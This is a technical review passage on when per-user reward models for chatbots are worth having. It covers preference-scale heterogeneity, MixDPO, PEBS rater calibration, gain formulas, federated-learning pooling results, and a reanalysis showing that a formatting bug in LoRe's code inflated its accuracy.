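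For practical work, Hess and Train recommend estimating the full covariance matrix without claiming to have separated its causes. They cite a 2013 comparison by Keane and Wasi, also on ten datasets, in which the best model sometimes had full covariance, sometimes scale alone and sometimes no correlation. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* (2010) found that ignoring differences in scale affected estimates of willingness to pay less than ignoring differences in taste. This is plausible because willingness to pay is a ratio of two weights, so a person's scale cancels out.

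### Information that would separate them

The scales of several judges can be compared if the judges have the same tastes. Two judges' log odds on the same comparison are then $s_1\Delta r$ and $s_2\Delta r$, and the ratio of these is the ratio of their scales. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) proves that the choices of experts who share one reward determine that reward and each expert's reliability, up to a common rescaling and shift. The model for psychiatrists in MENTAT also assumes a shared reward. A negative reliability would mean that an expert tends to choose the worse answer, but an expert who wants the opposite of what the others want would make the same choices.

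*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies the econometric scale model to chatbot comparisons. The scale depends on observed context and represents the judge's rationality or expertise. If people in some context care less about the measured features, the model will classify them as less rational.

Another approach is to ask how strongly a person prefers the chosen answer. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a model where each strength rating sets a known margin in units of reward and each prompt has its own noise scale. Suppose people prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1 and A to C by 2. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce all the margins, and the scale remains undetermined. If A beats C by only 1, no scores reproduce the margins, and the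 scale becomes identifiable. Identifying the scale this way requires several comparisons per prompt, but most prompts in their training data have only one pair of answers. Absolute judgments can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that the probabilities that an answer's value exceeds each of two fixed thresholds determine both its mean reward and its spread.

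The problem gets worse if people sometimes choose by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives each pair of answers an attention multiplier and a default tendency toward one of them. Any rewards then fit the choice rates perfectly if each pair's default equals the observed log odds minus attention times the reward gap, so the choice rates don't determine even the ranking of the answers. Neither a prior on rewards nor more comparisons of the same kind can help.

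### A distribution of preference strengths

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give an answer as the reward. The chance of preferring one answer to another is $\sigma(\beta\Delta r)$, with one value of $\beta$, often 0.1, for every comparison. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, instead draw $\beta$ from a lognormal or gamma distribution, whose parameters they learn along with the model. The loss for one comparison is

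$$-\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\big]$$

The method does not use annotator identifiers, so it learns how strengths vary across a dataset but not any one person's scale. Because $\beta$ is always positive, the method also assumes that everyone agrees on which answer is better. Imai and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

Averaging over $\beta$ reduces the influence of comparisons that contradict the model. With the initial gamma distribution over $\beta$, a comparison that contradicts the model by a reward gap of 50 has less than a third of the influence it would have under ordinary DPO. This is sensible if the comparison was a careless click, but it also discounts comparisons from people whose tastes are the reverse of the majority's.

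Imai and colleagues trained two small models on three datasets and used GPT-4-Turbo to compare each model's answers with its answers before preference training. The table gives the trained model's win percentage on 425 held-out prompts per dataset.

| Dataset and model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
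| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, though only its gain on PRISM with Pythia was statistically significant. The gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on HH, both significant. Imai and colleagues say that the method collapses to a fixed strength when preferences are homogeneous, which should have left its results on HH close to DPO's. Because one language model judged every answer, the win rates are also weak evidence of whether the method better served people with different preferences.

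They propose the learned variance of $\beta$ as a measure of how diverse a dataset's preferences are, since the variance was generally lower on HH than on the other two datasets. But the average $\beta$ was also lower on HH, and halving everyone's $\beta$ would cut the variance to a quarter without making people any more alike. If each prompt has only one pair, we can't even tell from the comparisons whether $\beta$ varies, because averaging over $\beta$ gives a flatter curve than the logistic, and a fixed $\beta$ with smaller reward gaps would give the same probabilities.

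### A slope and an offset for each rater

Ratings carry information that choices lack. A person's slider scores show how generous she is and how widely she spreads them. In *PEBS*, a 2026 workshop paper, Arnav Raj models the score that person $u$ gives to answer $i$ as

$$y_{ui} = a_u\, r_i + c_u + \text{noise}$$

The reward $r_i$ comes from one model, which Raj trained on pooled PRISM comparisons and then kept fixed. The slope $a_u$ converts its rewards into the person's points, and the offset $c_u$ is the score the person would give an answer with a reward of zero. Raj fits both by least squares for each of 1,394 participants. He then uses the method of moments to estimate how much each varies between people, and shrinks each toward the population value with its own weight. He treats them separately because their correlation across people is only 0.09.

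The fitted offsets have a standard deviation of about 11 points between people, and the noise in one rating has a standard deviation of 23.5. After about five ratings, a person's own data therefore get half the weight in her offset. PRISM participants gave 49 scores each on average, so, as expected, partial pooling beats separate fits only slightly. With one slope and offset for everybody, the root-mean-square error on held-out scores was 25.5 points. The table gives the percentage by which each method reduced this error, first when Raj held out individual scores at random and then when he held out whole conversations.

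| Method | Scores held out at random | Whole conversations held out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate slope and offset, not shrunk | 7.02 | — |
| Shrunk slopes only | 0.74 | — |
| Shrunk offsets only | 7.46 | 4.70 |
| Shrunk slopes and offsets | 8.58 | 5.88 |
| P-GenRM | — | 8.13 |

The 8.58% reduction amounts to about two points on a 100-point slider, and shrinkage accounts for only 1.6 of the 8.58 percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the offsets. This gain appears even when Raj shuffles the rewards so that they carry no information about the answers, because the method is then learning only that some people give higher scores than others. Holding out whole conversations is a harder test, probably because scores from the same conversation share a topic and a mood. P-GenRM, which groups users into learned types, did better than PEBS on this test.

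The error fell for 1,002 participants, or 71.9%, and rose for the other 392. Results varied most among people with few ratings. Some of the 392 were probably unlucky in which of their scores Raj held out, while others are unusual. We can't tell the two groups apart from the percentages. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters wherever rare and extreme views matter.

Background characteristics couldn't replace the personal fits. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English predicted people's slopes and offsets. Only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

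Raj repeated the test on other data. On PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, the error fell by 9.66%, although using shrunk offsets alone or shrunk slopes alone increased it. On OASST2 messages grouped by author, the error fell by only 1.21%.

### Forecasting the gain from a pilot

A developer could estimate the gain from partial pooling before collecting everybody's ratings, using variances from a short pilot. Partially pooling the offsets reduces expected squared error by $w_u\tau^2$ relative to complete pooling. Raj's forecast adds the corresponding term for slopes, averages over people, and converts the result into a percentage of the shared calibrator's error. In PRISM, the offset term is about 105 for someone with 49 ratings. The actual reduction from offsets alone was about 94.

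The forecast gain on PRISM was 8.43%, and the actual gain was 8.58%. On PluriHarms, the forecast was 8.81% and the gain 8.64%. On OASST2, with different data and a different predictor from the replication above, the forecast was 8.37% and the gain 8.33%. The forecast was also exactly right for ratings grouped by Reddit community, but those groups are so large that shrinkage hardly matters.

The formula's forecast failed on MultiPref, where annotators compare two answers on a five-point scale instead of scoring each one. It predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the real gain was 0.47%. Raj treats the gap as a valid sign that the normal model doesn't fit such data. But the gap is visible only after running the full method, so a developer with only the pilot would have expected an 18% gain. This kind of data also most resembles the comparisons used to train reward models.

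### Failures on other models and with three ratings

The method's worst results come from a test that used rating criteria in place of individual raters. The HelpSteer2 dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated its five rating criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. He trained reward models on coherence scores alone, starting from four language models. Calibration then cut the coherence error by 42% for Phi-3 and by 20% for Mistral, although the Mistral result was too uncertain to count as a gain. It raised the coherence error by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. When he trained on verbosity scores instead, the coherence error fell by 42–43% for all four models, but the verbosity error rose.

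Raj notes that the Llama and Yi reward models gave nearly the same coherence score to every answer, though he doesn't claim that this caused the failure. A slope estimated from rewards that hardly vary is very uncertain, and five "raters" are far too few to estimate the variance between them. With real raters, he tested three reward models on both PRISM and PluriHarms, and results improved in all six combinations.

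Shrinkage beat the shared calibrator from five ratings per person onward, while unshrunk fits needed 20 to match it. More surprisingly, shrinkage did worse than the shared calibrator near three ratings. Raj's explanation, the trade-off between bias and variance in the shrinkage weight, can't account for this. If the analyst knows the variances, the expected saving $w_u\tau^2$ is positive for any number of ratings above zero.

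Partial pooling can do worse than complete pooling only if it gives a person's own offset more than twice the correct weight. With three ratings the correct weight is about 0.39, so the analyst would have to use more than 0.77. That would mean assuming that the offset deserves half the weight after less than one rating, when it actually takes about five. An error this large is possible when someone estimates the variances from very short records, because a line fitted to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating the noise.

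In Raj's simulations based on PRISM, estimating the variances raised the expected error by only about 0.2% when everyone's full records were available. He recommends using the shared calibrator until a person has given five ratings. A service with long records from earlier users could instead estimate the variances from those records and apply them to new users from the first rating.

### Rescaling never changes the winner

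Raj also proves that his method can't change which answer a person is predicted to prefer, as long as her slope is positive. The difference between two calibrated scores is

$$(a_u r_1 + c_u) - (a_u r_2 + c_u) = a_u\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

When a calibrator's scores for two responses are compared, the offset cancels and a positive slope leaves the sign of the difference unchanged, so the predicted choice stays the same. On PRISM, the shared and personal calibrators both predicted 68.34% of choices correctly, and only one of the 1,394 participants had a negative slope after shrinkage.

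Lower error on a person's ratings therefore isn't evidence that a system would choose better answers for her. If a developer generates several answers and shows the one with the highest reward, everyone with a positive slope would see the same answer, with or without PEBS. The same is true of any model in which people differ only by a positive scale, including MixDPO and the model for psychiatrists. To support a claim of personalization, a developer needs to show that the personal model predicts more choices correctly, or that it picks different answers that people prefer. Raj accepts that this would require a separate component.

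A small slope may also hide a difference in taste. Suppose a person dislikes the answers the reward model favours, so her ratings give a slope of −2, while the population slope is 6. If her data get a weight of 0.6, her shrunk slope is 1.2, and PEBS wrongly predicts that she mildly prefers those answers.

Scale still matters when a result depends on the size of a reward. PEBS improved the log-likelihood of held-out choices by 5.7% on average, but the median change was close to zero. Raj attributes the gain to a minority of people with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in every comparison, so the slopes must have produced it. In a small reinforcement-learning test, training on the uncorrected rewards collapsed once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point, while training on the shrunken rewards did not.

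In another experiment, Raj relabelled PRISM's comparisons with the corrected rewards and trained new chatbots on the result. Accuracy on people outside the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points for a Mistral model, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for a Llama model in a single run. But a positive rescaling doesn't change which response in a pair the reward model ranks higher, so the gain probably comes from replacing people's noisy choices with the reward model's predictions. Those predictions reflect the taste that people share, so relabelling also removes choices that reflect a different taste.

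## When a per-user reward model is worth having

PEBS reduced the error in predicted ratings without changing which answer anyone would get. Whether a per-user reward model can give people answers they like better depends on how much people differ, how well the available data measure those differences, and whether the differences change which answer is chosen.

### Choosing before and after meeting the person

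Barreto and colleagues describe the choice between two answers as a game. Let $z$ be the chance that a person prefers the first answer. In one version of the game, the player picks an answer before a random user arrives. The best strategy is to pick the answer that wins more often on average, and it succeeds with probability $\max(\mathbb{E}z,\ 1-\mathbb{E}z)$. In the other version, the player meets the user first and picks the answer that this user prefers more often. The gain from knowing the person is the difference between the two success rates:

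$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\ 1-z)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}z,\ 1-\mathbb{E}z\big)$$

Suppose that 70% of people prefer the first answer with probability 0.9 and the other 30% prefer it with probability 0.2. Always showing the first answer gives people the one they prefer 69% of the time. Showing the second answer to the 30%, who prefer it with probability 0.8, raises this to 87%. Now suppose that half of people prefer the first answer with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.6. Always showing the first answer then succeeds 75% of the time, and choosing separately for each person does no better, because everyone is more likely to prefer the first answer even though the strength of their preference differs.

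If the first answer is the population's favourite, the gain simplifies to $\mathbb{E}[\max(0,\ 1-2z)]$. Only people with a $z$ below one half contribute to it, and those who prefer the other answer more consistently contribute more. The spread of preferences alone is therefore a poor guide to the gain. In the population with no gain, $z$ has a standard deviation of 0.15. If half of people had a $z$ of 0.55 and half 0.45, the standard deviation would be only 0.05, but the gain would be 5 percentage points.

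A per-user reward model is more useful when the developer generates several answers to choose from. Suppose that the average person likes all the answers equally, and that each person's deviations from the average are independent across answers and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Showing each person her favourite answer then raises her expected reward by 0.56 with two answers, 1.03 with four and 1.77 with sixteen. Answers from a single model tend to be alike, so the real deviations, and therefore the gains, may be smaller.

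### The gain when tastes are uncertain

The game assumes the player learns a user's $z$ exactly, but a developer has only an estimate from a few judgments. Let $g$ be a person's reward for the first answer minus their reward for the second, and suppose $g$ is normally distributed across people with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$. Without personal data, the developer shows everyone the first answer if $m$ is positive and the second otherwise, so the expected reward relative to the second answer is $\max(m, 0)$.

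With personal data, the developer has a partially pooled estimate $\hat g$ for each person and shows the first answer if $\hat g$ is positive. These estimates have mean $m$ and variance $w\tau^2$ across people, where $w$ is the shrinkage weight. If the model is right, the average true gap among people with the same estimate equals that estimate, so the expected reward is $\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat g, 0)]$. For a normal distribution this has an exact formula, and the gain is

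$$s\,\varphi(m/s) + m\,\Phi(m/s) - \max(m, 0), \qquad s = \tau\sqrt{w}$$

Here $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

When $m = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, 31% of people prefer the second answer. If the developer knew everyone's taste exactly, the gain would be 0.20 units of reward, and people would prefer the answer they see about 69% of the time, up from 60%. With a shrinkage weight of 0.25, the gain is only 0.04. The table also shows the gain from using each person's own data to choose answers without shrinkage.

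| Shrinkage weight | Gain with partial pooling | Gain with own data only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If the compared answers are one unit apart, reaching a weight of 0.5 takes about 4 comparisons and reaching 0.8 takes about 17.

The gain is small at low weights because an estimate changes the choice only if it crosses zero, and strongly shrunken estimates rarely do. When the average person is indifferent ($m = 0$), even a strongly shrunken estimate favors one option, and cutting the weight from 1 to 0.25 only halves the gain, from 0.40 to 0.20. With $m = 1$, the same cut reduces the gain from 0.08 to 0.004. A developer with little data per person can expect most of the benefit on questions where the population is evenly split.

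In the warmth example, where $m$ and $\tau$ are both 0.5, even perfect knowledge of everyone's taste would give a gain of only 0.04. Four comparisons per person give no gain, because even someone who chose the cool response all four times would not get a negative estimate. With 48 comparisons per person, the gain is about 0.03.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, claim that taking the user into account is never worse than ignoring her. This is true if the developer knows her preferences, because neither gain formula can be negative, and it is true on average for estimates from a well-fitted hierarchical model. It is false when the estimates are noisy and have not been shrunk, as the last column of the table shows. Barreto and colleagues consider the case where all users agree. A reward model that can tell users apart then predicts no better than one that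 can't, and generally needs more training data to reach the same accuracy.

### When full pooling or none is nearly as good

A theorem from *federated learning* addresses the related question of when either simple method is good enough. In federated learning, devices such as phones train a model together without sending their raw data to a server. The standard algorithm, FedAvg, produces one model for all devices, which is complete pooling. In pure local training, each device fits its own model, which is no pooling.

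Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared the two when $N$ devices have about $n$ examples each. They measure how much the devices differ by $R^2$, the average squared distance between a device's true parameters and the mean of all devices' parameters. It plays the role of the between-person variance. Ignoring constants, the error of FedAvg is at most $1/(Nn) + R^2$, and that of local training at most $1/n$. They also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can have an error of a smaller order than

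$$\min(R^2,\ 1/n) + 1/(Nn)$$

FedAvg matches this limit when $R^2$ is below about $1/n$, and local training matches it when $R^2$ is above that. So one of the two is optimal up to a constant factor when the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the devices have similar amounts of data.

In the ratings model, the individual estimate also becomes more accurate than the population estimate once a user has given more than $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ ratings. At that break-even number, partial pooling has half the error of either estimate, which is its largest gain over the better of the two. This halving doesn't count as an improvement when a method only has to be "optimal up to a constant factor".

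Chen and colleagues say that constants matter in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better. They suggest training both simple models, testing them on held-out data and starting from the better one. In the journal version, *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning* (2023), they call the result an "approximate alternative" and add that training a shared model and then fine-tuning it on each device's data is also optimal under further conditions.

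FedProx, the federated learning equivalent of partial pooling, penalises each device's squared distance from a shared model. Chen and colleagues conjectured that it is also optimal, but could prove this only when the devices differ a lot or hardly at all. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Personalization in FedProx*, proved it for every level of difference, provided the developer tunes the penalty. When devices differ a lot, the largest penalty their proof allows is proportional to the noise divided by $nR^2$, the same form as the ideal penalty in the ratings model, $\sigma^2/(n\tau^2)$. For the simpler problem of estimating a single mean, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, found that under mild conditions, giving some weight to the global model always beats using the local model alone.

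These results concern the error in a model's parameters or predictions, so a developer can't tell from them whether anyone would get a different answer. In the population where half of people have a $z$ of 0.9 and half 0.6, people differ enough that separate models eventually predict choices better than a shared one, but showing everyone the first answer is already the best choice for each person.

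### Running a pilot

A developer can estimate the gain from a small study before building anything:

1. Sample pairs of answers that the system would really have to choose between. Ask a hundred or more people to judge several pairs each, and repeat some pairs.
2. Fit the hierarchical Bradley–Terry model. For a pair with feature difference $d$, the average gap $m$ is $\mu^\top d$ and its variance $\tau^2$ across people is $d^\top\Sigma d$.
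3. Decide how many judgments an ordinary user would supply, and compute the weight matrix $W$ that this number implies. Use $s^2 = d^\top W\Sigma\, d$ in the gain formula, and average the gain over the sampled pairs.
4. Compare the result with the cost of collecting the judgments, protecting people's privacy and keeping the personal estimates up to date.

The value of a per-user reward model depends heavily on which pairs of answers it has to compare. The answers in Community Alignment come from a language model that researchers prompted for diverse values, so reversals are probably more common there than among a chatbot's normal answers. If 90% of a system's choices are between a good answer and one that nearly everyone dislikes, the gain on the other 10% has to justify the whole project.

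The forecast also depends heavily on $\tau^2$. With $m = 0.5$, if the pilot estimate of $\tau^2$ is 0.5 and the true value is 1, the forecast gain is half the true gain. If 100 people make eight comparisons each, the standard error of the $\tau^2$ estimate is about 0.22. The estimated gain from perfect knowledge could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.27, even before allowing for uncertainty about $m$. If the bottom of that range wouldn't cover the costs, the developer should recruit more people for the pilot. Raj's forecasts for PEBS similarly used pilot variances, but predicted the error in ratings, which can fall without any reversals.

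Suppose that each comparison takes a user effort equivalent to half a unit of reward, and that she will later see 100 answers, each chosen from a pair with $m = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$. Eight comparisons bring a total gain of about 13 and take effort equivalent to 4, for a net benefit of about 9. Four comparisons, or 17, would leave a net benefit of about 8. If she will see only 10 answers, no number of comparisons is worth the effort. Ordinary use of the chatbot may supply judgments without extra effort, but they may be noisier, and the developer still has to store them securely.

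*HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) built a complete procedure of this kind for a different task, recognising people's daily activities from phone sensors. It tested four ways of adapting a shared model to a person, with 47 participants. For each participant, the procedure acquires another labelled example only if the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks, which include computing and a penalty for making someone's predictions worse. Under the main assumptions about the size of these drawbacks, it acquired no labels and kept the shared model for everybody.

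The shared model was already good, with an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.904. The best adaptation method raised this by 0.002 after ten labels. It meaningfully improved the score (by more than 0.01) for 10.6% of participants and meaningfully lowered it for 4.3%. Olayinka tested the procedure for deciding whether to personalize under 216 combinations of costs and thresholds, and it had the highest net benefit in 199. When labels were free, it ranked first in only 61% of combinations. It avoided harm only by declining to personalize, because its predictions of who would be harmed were worse than assuming the average rate of harm for everyone.

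This procedure estimates the value of only the next label, and a developer should not copy this. In the warmth example, one comparison never changes which answer a person sees, so its value is zero and a rule that looks one step ahead would stop at once, even though 48 comparisons do have value. This probably made little difference in Olayinka's study, since even ten labels hardly helped. For preference data, it is safer to compute the gain for several record lengths and choose the best one.

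### What a shopping history is worth

Rossi, McCulloch and Allenby (1996), in *The Value of Purchase History Data in Target Marketing*, estimated how much more a firm earns by tailoring coupons to each household than by sending everyone the same one. They fitted a random-coefficient choice model in which a household's tastes depend partly on its demographics, then worked out the best coupon for each household under different amounts of information. With even a fairly short purchase history, tailored coupons increased net revenue by 2.5 times as much as a blanket coupon did. With a single observed purchase, they increased it by 50% more than a blanket coupon did.

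Four comparisons were worth nothing in the warmth example, while one purchase is worth a lot here. A likely reason is that a firm can adjust a coupon's value in small steps, so even a slight change in a household's estimate improves the decision. But a choice between two answers improves only if the estimate changes sign.

Rossi and colleagues used the same kind of demand model both to choose the coupons and to calculate the revenue they would bring, which favours the model. Smith, Seiler and Aggarwal (2021), in *Optimal Price Targeting*, avoided this problem with supermarket data on mayonnaise. To evaluate a model, they kept only the shopping trips on which the actual price matched the one the model would have offered that customer. They weighted each trip by one over the probability of that price, so that common prices didn't dominate the result.

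Hierarchical choice models earned 13–16.7% more profit than a blanket coupon. Machine-learning methods ranged from a loss of 30.7% to a gain of 14.9%, depending on the method and its inputs. Purchase histories improved profits greatly, but demographics had only a small effect. With demographics alone, several machine-learning methods did worse than the blanket coupon. *Competitive Coupon Targeting* cautions that rival firms end up in a prisoner's dilemma when they can all target customers who switch brands.

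How well a model predicted new purchases had almost no correlation with how much profit it made, which is the most useful finding for reward models. Accuracy on held-out comparisons could mislead a developer in the same way, since it counts every pair equally, including those where everybody agrees. A developer could copy the method used for the mayonnaise data by having the chatbot sometimes show one of several answers at random and record whether the user liked it. The developer would then judge each reward model using only the cases where the user saw the answer that model would have picked.

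### The argument for personalizing by default

Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers shouldn't wait for such evidence. In this view, training on pooled preferences serves an imaginary average user and wrongly treats disagreement as noise. If 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with nuanced caveats, the trained model will be direct with everyone.

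The gain formula shows that a 60/40 split can mean very different things:

| Who makes up the 60/40 split | Success with one answer | Success with personal answers | Same choice twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose the direct answer, 40% never do | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% choose it with probability 0.8, 40% with probability 0.3 | 60% | 76% | 64% |
| Everybody chooses it with probability 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 52% |

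The argument holds in the first two cases but not in the third, where the disagreement is noise. The last column gives the chance that a person makes the same choice on two occasions. A pilot should repeat some pairs to estimate this chance.

Gârbacea makes a stronger point about people who are in the minority on several features at once. If each of three independent features splits people 60/40, only 22% of people agree with the majority on all three. A model tuned to the majority on each feature would disagree with the other 78% on at least one.

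Gârbacea also claims that personalization is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it helps people with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. This is true if the developer knows everyone's taste, but not if the developer has to estimate it. In the earlier example where one person in ten prefers short answers, using five judgments per person and the ideal two-type prior greatly reduces errors overall. It cuts the minority's error rate from 100% to 41%, but raises the majority's from zero to 2%.

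Most users seem satisfied with current chatbots, but that may not mean the chatbots are good enough. Gârbacea argues that satisfied users have never seen a personalized alternative, and that high average satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. Both are fair reasons to run a pilot that gives people the alternative.

The average gain can also hide a large gain for a minority. If 95% of people have a $z$ of 0.9 and 5% have a $z$ of 0.1, personalization raises the average success rate by only 4 percentage points, but it raises the minority's from 10% to 90%. A developer who cares about fairness may think this justifies personalization even when the average gain doesn't, and could report the gain for people with reversed preferences alongside the average.

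Critics also say that preferences are too unstable to learn from. Gârbacea answers that some, such as a taste for a certain style, are fairly stable, and that the remedy for instability is better models, not less personalization. But instability reduces the possible gain. Suppose that half of the variance in $g$ is stable and the rest depends on a person's mood or situation. In the example with $m = 0.5$ and $\tau = 1$, an unlimited record of her past choices would then be worth 0.10 instead of 0.20. A better model can recover the rest only if it can infer her current mood or situation.

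Gârbacea points to systems that serve thousands of small per-user modifications of a language model on a single graphics processor. Storing a short list of preference weights for each person takes even fewer resources, so computing requirements are unlikely to decide whether a per-user model is worth having. Privacy is a more serious concern, as Gârbacea acknowledges. A system can infer someone's political views, health or finances from harmless-looking preferences about style and content. This risk is hard to quantify, but a developer can ask whether a smaller set of features would bring nearly the same gain.

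Gârbacea considers tone, length, format and technical level suitable for personalization, wants safeguards such as user control for topics that involve people's values, and would keep factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. The last restriction has to come from outside the gain formula, because the formula gives a positive gain for showing a flattering falsehood to people who prefer it to the truth.

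## Whether per-user terms help on real preference data

A pilot study can be used to forecast how much personal terms should add. Several research teams have measured the gain directly by fitting personal weights to some of each person's choices and predicting the rest. Their main results range from no gain to 8.5 percentage points, and two studies with opposite findings use nearly the same hierarchical model.

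### Own weights, population weights and a stranger's weights

The basic test compares how well a person's own weights and the population weights predict that person's held-out choices. A better score for the personal weights doesn't prove that they capture individual taste, because a personal model may also have more parameters or a better-tuned penalty. One way to check is to predict the same choices with another person's weights. If those do as well as the person's own, the improvement doesn't come from capturing individual taste.

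PEBS, which hardly ever changed a predicted choice, would show no gain on this test.

It helps to know how large a gain to expect. Suppose the reward gap between two answers is the sum of a shared gap, with variance $v$ across comparisons, and a personal deviation, with variance $\tau^2$. Suppose both are normal, and a person's data recover a share $w$ of the variance of her deviations. If we approximate the logistic curve by a normal one, her partially pooled weights predict this share of her choices correctly:

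$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi \arctan\sqrt{\frac{v + w\tau^2}{2.9 + (1-w)\tau^2}}$$

Setting $w=0$ gives the accuracy of the population model. The table shows how many percentage points personal terms add when the population model predicts 67% of choices correctly.

| Personal variance as a share of shared variance | $w = 0.2$ | $w = 0.5$ | $w = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
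| 1 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 6.9 |

Accuracy is not very sensitive to the personal terms because it changes only when they reverse a prediction. Comparing a person's own weights with a stranger's is more sensitive. In the middle cell of the table, a person's own weights score 68.2%, the population weights 67.0% and a stranger's weights 65.9%, so the gap to the stranger's weights is about twice the gap to the population weights.

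### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues' method, Reward Basis Decomposition, fits the population weights and each user's deviations together, so setting every deviation to zero leaves a single reward model for all users.

One test of partial pooling used the 200 English-language annotators from Community Alignment. It held out whole conversation turns, leaving about 135 training pairs per person and 9,010 test pairs in total. The published reward model that supplied the features predicted 64% of the test choices, and the partially pooled model predicted 67%. Removing all the per-user terms changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019, or about six of the 9,010 pairs, so the improvement came from the shared weights.

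To check whether too strong a penalty had caused this result by shrinking everyone to the population, the researchers refitted the model with penalties from 16 down to zero. The personal terms never helped. The researchers had originally chosen a penalty of 10, the largest value in their search, as usually happens when people hardly differ. But the settings they searched differed by only about 0.001 in validation accuracy, so this choice by itself is weak evidence that people hardly differ.

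The personal terms also brought no gain for people with more data, either the 141 with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen other person's weights. The researchers also split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted shared weights to each. Weights from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for weights fitted to that other half.

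They also tried adapting to new people by fitting the shared part to 140 annotators, freezing it, and learning only a deviation for each of 60 others. The table gives the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Pairs from the new person | Population weights | Adapted weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
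| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never beat the population weights. At five pairs per person, it did worse by less than one standard deviation, and too little shrinkage could explain the gap. With this method, the same penalty setting implies a prior variance 27 times larger at five pairs per person than at 135, so if the researchers kept the setting unchanged, the new people's estimates shrank far too little. A well-tuned hierarchical model would have lost almost nothing, but it might not have gained anything.

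### Tastes planted on purpose

A method may find no personal tastes because it cannot detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 people with known tastes, each liking some of ten concepts and disliking others. Each person judged 240 pairs of answers drawn from a shared pool of 1,200 answers. One set of weights for everybody correctly predicted 52% of held-out choices, while each person's own weights predicted 91%. Averaged over four runs, a person's own weights were 40 percentage points more accurate than another person's.

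Another test kept the feature differences from real PRISM comparisons but replaced the variation along one direction with an artificial signal. Half the people favoured that direction and half opposed it. With 15 comparisons per person, personal weights predicted 88% of choices and shared weights 57%. Without the signal, personal weights predicted 54% of choices.

These controls show that the method works when tastes are strong and the features capture them, but they are less informative about ordinary tastes. The researchers computed the simulated people's choices from the same features the method uses, with no random noise, and dropped pairs between which a person was nearly indifferent. In PRISM, the planted signal was half the median length of a feature difference, while a random direction among 4,096 dimensions typically picks up about 1/64 of that length, so the signal was roughly 30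 times as strong as the natural variation along such a direction. The researchers tried no strength between zero and this one, so we don't know how weak a taste the method can detect. They say that weaker or differently encoded preferences may exist.

### Brackets in the rejected answers

An earlier paper, *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), learned a few reward functions from everybody and gave each person positive weights on them that add up to one. On PRISM, it reported predicting 71.0% of held-out choices, compared with 62.5% for one shared model. For new people, it reported a gain of 10 points from fewer than four comparisons per person. That is hard to believe, because the largest gain in the table of expected gains is 6.9 points, and that gain requires data that recover 80% of a person's taste.

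When Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code, they found that it stored the chosen answer as plain text and the rejected answer as a list, so every rejected answer reached the language model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen answer from the formatting alone, in both the training and test data. LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices with this error and about 59% when both answers had the same format, which was no better than the published reward model it started from.

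They also found and corrected an error in the code, which used the wrong part of the network as its reference reward. On the Community Alignment data, the corrected LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but 61% of the test choices, three percentage points less than the starting model. This is overfitting, which a penalty on the deviations would have limited.

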